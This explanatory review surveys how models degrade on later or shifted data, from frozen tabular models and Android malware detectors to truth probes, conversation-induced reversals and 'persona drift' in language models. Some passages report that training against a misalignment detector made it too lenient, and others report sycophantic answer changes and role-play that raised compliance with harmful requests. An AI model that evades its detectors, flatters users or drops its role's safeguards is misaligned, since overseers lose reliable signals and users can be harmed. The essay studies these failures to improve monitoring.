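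Simulations by Clymer and colleagues do not settle the question either. In a population of 10,000 simulated agents, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. With fewer slow-drifting agents at the start, much more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. In a second simulation, training against a detector gradually made the detector too lenient, and alignment collapsed. Adding a large enough penalty for distorting the detector prevented the collapse. Such a penalty might arise if the detector relied on internal patterns that the model needed for other tasks. A small experiment on real models was inconclusive. Fine-tuning produced little drift in a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, while in GPT-4o mini misalignment first rose and then fell. Clymer and colleagues guess that the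 hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic, though they consider it a real possibility for more capable systems.

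## Tests of unchanged models on later or different data

The simplest way to find out how long a model stays valid is to test it, unchanged, on later data. A researcher trains the model on records up to a certain date, freezes its weights, and scores it on two sets of records that were not in its training data, one from the training period and one from a later period or another place. Any systematic gap between the scores comes from the data, because the model is the same in both tests. Most such tests use archived records that the model did not influence, so they leave out feedback loops. Machine-learning researchers more often split their records at random, which puts every period into both the training and the test data and hides the gap.

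In an early handwriting competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, the training samples came from Census workers and the test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out Census writing did much worse on the students' writing, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum recount in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026). Yann LeCun later mixed the two sources to make MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which removed this shift between training and test data.

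WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets whose test data come from different hospitals, camera sites or years than the training data. On its slides of lymph-node tissue, standard models recognised tumours with about 93% accuracy at the hospitals that had supplied the training data and about 70% at a new hospital. Wild-Time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) focused on changes over time, using five datasets. Performance fell by an average of 20% between the training period and later data, and existing methods for handling distribution shift did little to help.

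### Four kinds of model on 32 datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, applied the design to 32 datasets covering flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 shares, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained a ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

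They simulated deployment 20,000 times. Each time they picked a random deployment date, trained on the preceding year of data, and tested the model at a random later date. They then computed

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at deployment

A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new. The study included only pairs with an initial R² between 0.7 and 0.9, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. The effect of a given ratio on R² depends on the initial R². If the error doubles and the outcome's variance stays the same, an R² of 0.9 falls to 0.8, but one of 0.7 falls to 0.4.

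Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. In the gradual pattern, error rose linearly or more slowly, and sometimes fell. In the explosive pattern, a model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network predicted the Basel weather accurately for about a year and then failed, while a ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In the third pattern, the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so an operator who checked only the average would have missed the change. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher seasonal error peaks than one trained on a full year.

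The 91% figure is the proportion of pairs that degraded in a simulation, not the proportion of deployed tools that fail. Vela and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for counting a pair as degraded, so the figure may include small rises in error that no user would notice. Elsewhere they use a doubling of the error as a cut-off, but they report results against it for only two sample datasets. The pairs are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, and a single storm can affect many airports just as a market crash can affect many shares. Nobody maintained the simulated models, whereas an operator might retrain a real one every month. However, the study also excluded data with abrupt changes, which would have caused more models to fail.

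A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the data change. Vela and colleagues correctly observe that two models can age differently on the same data, but this does not show, as they conclude, that ageing is separate from data drift. Models differ in how they respond to the same change. A random forest, for instance, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest one in its training year, whereas a linear model can.

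Several frozen models continued to perform well on later data. One model of patient traffic had a nearly constant error for several years, even though the data contained serious outliers and a downward trend. The choice of model therefore matters, and a random split of the data may not show which model is best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight tabular datasets from industrial applications and found that splitting the data by date instead of at random changed how methods ranked. Dong, Sinha and colleagues used British records from 2012 to 2016 to train models that predict death after cardiac surgery. All of the models performed worse on records from 2017 to 2019, according to the study's published *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2024).

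### Language models after their training data end

Large language models have a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training text ends. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested eight models on 31,510 questions generated from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 81% to 64% on the true-or-false questions.

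Some of this decline comes from refusals, which are reasonable when a model is asked about events after its cutoff. They make the model less useful but hardly less trustworthy. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and one model, Mixtral, refused so often that its yearly accuracy fell to 36%. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable world events, also found that accuracy fell and refusals rose for 2023 to 2025.

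Later questions might also be harder. To account for this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave the same questions to models with different training cutoffs. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored about the same, 0.23 and 0.21, so greater general ability does not explain DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions.

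More recent models still show the drop. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built questions from 2,226 dated American financial facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of these facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The models could not search the web.

| Model | Correct inside its knowledge window | Correct after it |
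|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% |
| Chance | about 27% | about 27% |

Qian and colleagues set the end of each window where accuracy drops, so some difference between the columns results from the method. But GPT-5's measured end matches its developer's stated cutoff of September 2024, which makes the fall from 83% to 39% hard to dismiss. For some other models, the stated cutoff is a poor guide to the measured one. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but it kept responding that it knew the answers until early 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs because it acquires knowledge at different phases of training.

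Researchers who lack truly later data sometimes tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, but this does not work. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge dropped from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Li and colleagues found that a similar instruction removed only about half of models' advantage on events before their cutoffs.

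Tests of this kind mostly measure missing facts. If the yen moved after a model's training ended, neither its weights nor the question contains the new exchange rate, and no readout could recover it. A model is brittle in the stricter sense only if the input contains enough information and the model fails to use it. Dai and colleagues tried to separate missing facts from brittleness by giving models the article each question came from. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined as the questions became more recent, which they attribute to outdated internal representations. A less worrying explanation is that a model has both the article and its memory of the event for older events, but only the article for recent ones.

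Thomas and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of dated language. They trained small language models, each on web text from a single year, and tested every model on every year. From each model's loss they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on the same text

The subtraction removes the effect of some test years being harder to predict than others. In all three collections of web text, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the model's year and the text's year. It grew faster when the model was older than the text, as is always the case in deployment, than when the model was newer.

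For large models, whether scores rise or fall on newer data depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. Both did worse at predicting citations with more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. The news data ends in 2020, almost certainly before the models' training cutoff, so the improvement doesn't show how they handle events they weren't trained on. It does show that scores can change with the date of the material for reasons other than the training cutoff. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the previous year's score predicted a given year's score with about one-third less error than the average of all earlier years did.

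Further training recovers part of the loss. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web text from after their cutoffs. On news questions from after the cutoff, five models improved and one small model got slightly worse. The average gain was 0.043 in macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives each answer category equal weight, and the largest was 0.09. The models also gained 0.027 on events from before the cutoff, so more than half of the improvement may not come from newer knowledge. On true-or-false questions about later events, the model that gained most changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right, but also changed 13% from right to wrong.

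Recent labelled examples can help too. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to classify the root causes of software vulnerabilities. Training on examples from the latest year made the model 2.6 percentage points more accurate on the next year's data than training on the same number of examples from all earlier years. For further training on medical abstracts, the latest year of text was always the best choice, but for papers on arXiv, a repository for research in physics, mathematics and computing, it was best in only 12 of 18 cases.

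Search tools reduce the harm from missing facts. Dai and colleagues let models retrieve news articles from before the date of each question, which improved many scores, but the downward trend remained. One Llama model sometimes did worse with retrieved articles than without them when the articles were older than its training data.

### Malware detectors and authors who adapt

Unlike shifts in exchange rates, some changes in malware are deliberate attempts to evade detectors. *DRMD* (2025) explains that malware authors adapt their programs to resemble harmless apps, while harmless apps also change as developers add features. A trait that correlates with malware can therefore disappear because detectors rely on it.

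*LAMDA* (2025) documented the decline of malware detectors on over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied 858,859 apps from the same years. They recorded static features, such as the permissions each app requests, as well as what the app did when run and how its functions call one another. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and never updated the detectors. The table gives average results for gradient-boosted trees on static features. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

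| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Most of the decline in performance occurred within three or four years, and AUC recovered slightly afterwards. Averages over such long periods are rough because F1 varied widely from year to year.

F1 fell much further than AUC, and the two declines call for different remedies. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks apps, whereas F1 also depends on the alarm threshold and on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.86 if half of all apps are malware but 0.58 if one in twenty is, even though those two rates are unchanged. Some of the fall in F1 may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold or a different share of malware. The fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.84 means the detector ranks apps less accurately,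 which changing the threshold cannot fix.

When Kamol and colleagues combined the three kinds of feature, F1 for the same type of model in 2018–2025 rose from 0.36 to 0.48, but AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The higher F1 is somewhat inflated because the benchmark reports the best combination for each test period.

Frequent retraining helped more. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two published adaptation methods scored 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. The other method, with the same number of labels, scored only 0.52 and 0.21. *DRMD* cites one estimate that a typical company can manually review 80 samples a day. Although labels are scarce, 400 a month is only about 13 a day, so updating a detector regularly is feasible. Even the better method, however, scored lower in the later period.

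### Changed inputs or a changed relation

A model's accuracy can drop because the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift) or because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed (concept drift). Researchers can estimate how much each contributes if they have labelled data from both periods or places.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts whether people have a high income. In the region where it was trained, 80% of people are employees and 20% are self-employed. Its error rate is 10% for employees and 30% for self-employed people, or 14% overall. In a new region, half the people are self-employed. The error rate is still 10% for employees but rises to 50% for self-employed people, or 30% overall. With the old error rates and the new mix, the overall error rate would be 20%. The changed mix explains 6 of the 16 additional percentage points, and the changed relation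 between the model's inputs and income for self-employed people explains the other 10.

The answer depends on which mix of inputs we use for the comparison. With the old mix, the changed relation would explain only 4 points. Some inputs may also occur in only one of the two places, so the relations can't be compared on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) address both problems in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced the WhyShift benchmark. They compare the old and new relations on a shared mix, weighted towards inputs that are common in both datasets. This divides the loss into three parts: a greater share of familiar but difficult inputs, a changed relation on the shared inputs, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

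Across five tabular datasets and more than 86,000 model configurations, they found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind of shift. Many methods for making models robust assume that only the mix of inputs changes, in which case a developer can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. If the relation has changed, the old labels are misleading under any weighting, and someone has to collect new labels or record an additional variable. In the income example, self-employed people in the new region may work in different trades. If the records omit the trade, the relation between the recorded inputs and income changes, even if each trade pays the same in both regions.

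Developers cannot tell which kind of shift has occurred by measuring the inputs alone. Kamol and colleagues compared each feature's distribution in every year with its distribution in 2013. Features of program structure changed most, and they changed more in harmless apps than in malware. This suggests that ordinary software development causes much of the shift, but the comparison does not measure how much each change reduced accuracy.

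### Refitting the last layer

A model's score can drop because the representation lost the relevant information or because the readout stopped using it correctly. To distinguish these causes, a researcher keeps the encoder fixed and fits a new last layer, usually linear, to labelled new data, as in probing. Retraining the whole model on the same data provides a comparison.

| New last layer restores accuracy? | Retraining the whole model restores it? | Most likely location of the fault |
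|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The old readout |
| No | Yes | The encoder |
| No | No | The inputs, which no longer contain enough information, or too few new examples |

The hospital model that relied on test orders belongs in the last row because routine ordering had made an order a weak sign of infection.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested networks on datasets including Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background strongly predicts the type of bird. An ordinary network reached about 75% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. When the researchers refitted only the last layer on a small set of images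 with balanced combinations, this worst-case accuracy rose to about 93%. The earlier layers had represented the birds well, but the original last layer had put too much weight on the background.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, where they retrained the last layer on labelled images from the new setting. They argue that ordinary training often already learns adequate features, and that finding a last layer that works in a new environment is harder. If they are right, a few labelled examples from the new setting may be enough to repair many models.

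The fault can also lie in the earlier layers. For images degraded by noise or blur, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that retraining only the first few layers worked best. Such damage distorts the signal before it reaches the later layers, so a new last layer would receive worse features. The static malware detectors are limited even more strictly by their fixed list of features, which Kamol and colleagues built from 2013 apps and reduced from 501,525 entries to 2,390. That list can't include a permission that Android introduced in 2020, so no new last layer could use that permission.

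A successful refit shows that the old vectors contain something that predicts the new labels, but it may be another correlate. If Kirichenko and colleagues had refitted the last layer on photographs in which most waterbirds appeared over land, the new readout could have scored well by reversing its use of the background. They avoided this by balancing the combinations of bird and background, which they could do because they knew the background was the correlate. A hospital or security company that refits a model on last month's records usually doesn't know the correlates, so it needs to test the refitted model on data from another period or site.

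## Experiments that read the internals of unchanged language models

Refitting the last layer of an image network helps show whether a fault lies in the encoder or the readout. Researchers have studied the same question in language models by fitting probes to their internal activity. Much of this work concerns truth, partly because true-or-false labels are easy to check and a reliable truth probe could expose a model's false statements.

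### How to train and test a truth probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. To build a truth probe, a researcher has the unchanged model process statements whose truth is known and saves the vector z at one layer, usually for the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole statement. A logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that

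score = w · z + b

is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, so papers often speak of a "truth direction". Finally, the researcher computes the AUC on statements that were left out of the fitting. An AUC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but has the labels the wrong way round, so the information is there.

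A probe's accuracy can depend on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But their AUC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers encode whether the words in a statement, such as "Paris" and "France", belong together, and adding "not" doesn't change that.

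### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still tell true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unusual. They fitted over 2,000 probes to ten models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The material ranged from simple true-or-false statements to exam questions and common misconceptions. They paired each multiple-choice question with one of its candidate answers and labelled the pair true if the answer was correct.

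They then altered the text in ways that are supposed to preserve its meaning. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label.

To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity:

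perplexity = exp(−average log probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The training data of one model family, OLMo, are public, so the researchers could check perplexity directly against them. Versions with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in the training data (correlation −0.69).

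On the original simple statements, three methods each had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B: a linear probe, a small neural network used as a probe, and P(True). P(True) involves prompting the model to say whether a statement is correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, without reading internal activity. AUC fell as perplexity rose with all three methods.

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline with a "standardized" slope but do not explain the scaling. If they had scaled both perplexity and AUC to a standard deviation of 1, as the word usually implies, the slope would equal the correlation and could not be below −1. They report −1.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions and −5.30 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so only the direction of the slopes is safe to interpret. For the neural-network probe, 38 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset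 have a negative slope. The two exceptions are Gemma models on the exam questions, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes. A flat slope doesn't always show that a probe is robust, because an AUC that starts near 0.5 has little room to fall. The smallest Llama started at 0.59, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

Many earlier studies trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on different ones, so a failure could have come from the probe rather than the representation. For each type of alteration, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on altered statements and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A new probe, like a refitted last layer, can use information that has moved, so a low AUC is better evidence that the representation has become less informative.

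Old probes had often failed on negated statements, but new probes trained on negated statements did as well as the old ones had on statements without negation. The information was therefore still present in the model's internal activity, and the old probes had failed to detect it. P(True) nevertheless fell on negated statements, so the model's later layers made worse use of that information.

The evidence that the representation degrades has some gaps. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original text and reused it for the altered text. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelled word, truth might become readable only in a later layer. They also read only the last token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which looked for a different property, found that last-token probes consistently did poorly and that probes using every token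 did better. Some alterations may also change the meaning of the text. A typo in a date can make a true statement false, and a machine translation can lose the point of a question. Even a perfect representation would then not match the label.

Translation also fits poorly with the claim that unfamiliarity causes the decline, since it lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Topics with lower perplexity did not show smaller declines either. AUC on world-history questions was 0.83 before alteration and fell steeply, whereas AUC on sociology questions started at 0.80 and fell much less. The history questions were about ten times as long, so length may explain some of the difference.

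AUC declined about as fast for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form as it did for the full set. A good benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that the underlying representation is robust to a change of wording. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to type stray punctuation, so the study is better evidence of what a model has learned than of how often it will fail in use.

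### One truth direction or several

Even with ordinary wording, a probe fitted to one kind of truth may not work on another, and the published results seem to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, although probes for three tests of factual recall did transfer to one another. The probe directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and the paper concludes that there is no universal truth direction.

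Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe's failure to transfer shows only that one dataset was not enough to identify a general direction. They wrote statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. These probes failed on some kinds of lying, but a single probe trained on all the datasets, including the lies, did about as well as the best specialised ones. In earlier work that they cite, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

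They also explain why probes at right angles may still read the same thing. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Take one probe with weights (1, 3, 0) and another with weights (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.1. But if the second and third coordinates of the internal activity hardly ever vary, both probes rank every statement in almost the same order. Real models are like this. The vectors in this study had 8,192 coordinates but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

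weighted similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

In the example, the weighted similarity is almost 1. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore come from how researchers compared directions.

Other evidence suggests that general directions are clearer in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that probes were well calibrated on some question-answering tasks.

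But the model may not use a general direction that a probe can read. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activity of a smaller Llama model along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth, the model favoured correct answers slightly more, whereas pushing it along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. By Harding's criteria, the general direction carries information about truth, but it is doubtful whether the model uses it to answer questions.

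The probes trained on the five kinds of statement failed mainly when the context gave the model a reason to assert something false. In one test, a user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer, and the model changed its answer to agree. The probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on these sycophantic answers. They transferred better to such answers in the base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, but the transfer was still weak.

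In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies because the statements went against the user's request. On those labels, the AUC would be near 0 for a probe that tracked literal truth and near 1 for one that tracked the user's expectations. The AUC was again about 0.55, so the probes tracked neither.

### Facts that flip during a conversation

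A long conversation can change the context much more than a single instruction does. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a conversation about consciousness reversed how Google's Gemma 3 27B represented answers on that topic. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer and half with "no", and supplied both answers to every question. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each answer, so they could compare how it represented the factual and non-factual answers regardless of which it would have chosen.

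One experiment began with a prompt declaring "opposite day", followed by two examples of absurd answers, such as the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. A probe fitted without this prompt had cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. After the prompt, the two groups swapped sides of the probe's boundary. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. The probe may have been detecting which answer was appropriate in the situation, which is normally the factual one.

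To exclude this correlate, the researchers fitted a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, keeping the factual labels the same in both cases. They summarised its performance with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −3, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the margin, because it is calculated from differences, and this helps to distinguish a real reversal from a general shift in the scores.

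The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the discussion of consciousness, the model's part included claims about its own experience. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

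| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation | After opposite-day prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% | 12% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% | 27% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported | 46% |
| Chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% | not reported |

People disagree about whether a language model could have conscious experiences, so the labels for some questions in the first conversation are open to dispute. The labels in the chakras conversation are less disputable, and it produced the same reversal. Gemma had not written its side of the dialogue, but the results were similar when the researchers gave it the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies.

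Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play, in which the representation fits the part the model plays in the conversation. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin also moved part of the way back when the chakras conversation was extended with a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier responses. A model that had lost its knowledge would be unlikely to recover so quickly.

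Stories had a much weaker effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved it only somewhat more. The text's content therefore seems to matter less than whether the model appears to have asserted it.

Smaller versions of Gemma changed less. The 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. In Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result, because its accuracy on the consciousness questions was close to chance even without a conversation.

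The researchers tested few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and they do not know what mechanism causes the reversals. They read the model's activity after it had answered, so it is hard to tell whether the representation influences the answer. A separate experiment altered the activity just before the answer. Pushing it in a direction that normally favours "yes" instead favoured "no" after the conversation about chakras, but had roughly its usual effect after the one about consciousness. Controls based on internal directions can therefore also fail in some new contexts.

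### Old probes in longer texts

These reversals differ in an important way from the declines under unusual wording. Lampinen and colleagues did not fit a new probe within the long conversations, so their results show that the original probe failed there, but not whether a new one would have worked.

An experiment on a simpler property shows how a probe can fail on new data even when the information is still present. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted a direction to words processed in isolation, then applied it to words in running text. At an early layer of Llama 2 7B, the direction's AUC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 in running text. At later layers, as the model combined more of the preceding text into each word's vector, the direction did much worse than a probe fitted to running text, which could still detect the property.

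Developers who use probes to monitor deployed models have had a similar problem with long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained one probe on inputs of up to a million tokens. That probe had a test error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. Another probe, with a design better suited to long inputs, had an error of 2.53% after training only on short ones. So length alone doesn't necessarily make a probe fail. But this result doesn't address the harder problem in the chakras conversation, where the context reversed what the direction meant.

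### Changes in stated beliefs and persona

Conversations also change what models output, even when nobody is trying to make them play a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. When the other model used factual arguments to persuade it, it did so in 72.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% of cases after debate and 27.2% after persuasion.

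Reading without debate had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. When models did their own research instead, the changes were mostly smaller, and GPT-5's was 1.7%. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a figure that small may be mostly noise. Hiding up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shifts. The researchers suggest that the overall framing of the texts mattered more than specific information about the topic.

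These figures measure the models' outputs, not their representations. A moral dilemma also has no agreed correct answer, so a change of position is not necessarily a loss of validity, and it might be an improvement if it follows a good argument. Even so, an operator who tested a model's views at the start of a session would not know its views at the end. The model's answers could also give a wrong impression of how it would act. In persuasion lasting two to ten rounds, the models' stated positions changed early, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

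Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an internal counterpart to such changes. They instructed three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged the internal activity over many responses in each role. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the average when the model behaved as its usual assistant. The result is a direction that indicates how closely the model's current activity resembles its normal behaviour:

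assistant axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, another language model wrote the user's side. All three models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In a separate test, models that had moved further away were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52), although the role they played also mattered. A model playing a demon was about as far from the assistant as one playing an angel, but gave more harmful responses.

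The researchers call this movement "persona drift", although the weights never changed and the movement was less gradual than the name suggests. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's next position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Gemma's factuality margin also swung quickly during the scripted argument, which is consistent with this. A model may therefore return to its usual behaviour soon after the subject changes, unless earlier messages still influence it.

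There is also some causal evidence that the assistant axis affects behaviour. Pushing activity away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Preventing activity from moving too far in that direction reduced harmful responses to role-based prompts by nearly 60% in two models, with almost no loss on tests of ability. These results don't show that a model's representation of facts moves along with its persona.

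Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types of person from the past. For each one, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If role-playing has this effect, the statements the character would have believed should move to the "true" side of a truth probe.

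With a detailed role prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time it was asked. The truth probe rated the character's false beliefs as slightly less false than the matched statements, but the two sets of scores stayed close together and on the false side. Giving the model examples of the character's answers or lightly fine-tuning it had a similar effect, though some heavier forms of retraining moved the scores further.

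This seems to contradict the chakras result. The two experiments used different models, topics and types of question, any of which might explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is how open the pretence was. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model which character to play, whereas Lampinen and colleagues replayed dialogue in which the model seemed to have made the strange claims itself. The weak effect of stories, which are openly fictional, fits this explanation. The position of the statements is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues mainly put them in the user's part of the conversation but got similar results when they put them in the model's part.

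Their probe, trained on plain text, also worked on statements formatted as part of a chat, with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama. At layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance. An experimenter who read only those layers could have concluded that the chat format destroyed the model's representation of truth.

### Three explanations and a way to separate them

One explanation for all these failures is that the model has no stable representation of truth. The results on unusual wording support this most directly, since even new probes lost accuracy, though this may reflect a poor choice of layer and token. The explanation fits the conversation results less well, because a model without any representation of the topic should give a margin near zero. The margins instead became clearly negative, so factual and non-factual answers were still distinct.

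The probe may instead have found a correlate of truth. This certainly happened with the first opposite-day probe, and probably with the early-layer probes that got negation backwards. Training on more varied data rules out some correlates, as it did for Ying and colleagues, but only those the researchers thought to vary. Opposite day uses an explicit rule to separate the factual answer from the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe that has learned to ignore that rule may still respond to what a sincere speaker in the conversation would assert.

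In the role-play explanation, the model represents what its current role would assert. This accounts for the swings during the argument and the partial recovery after self-criticism. But it cannot hold for every role, since an instruction to play Darwin barely changed the truth scores. It also overlaps with the previous explanation, because what a helpful assistant would assert correlates with truth. The two explanations differ on whether the model still represents the truth somewhere while it plays another role.

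To find out, researchers could fit new probes inside the conversations that caused the reversals. They would need equal numbers of true and false statements on the topic, and the role would have to assert half of each and deny the other half, so that its assertions don't predict the truth. They could then train one probe to detect whether a statement is true and another to detect whether the role would assert it, and test both on new statements in the same conversation.

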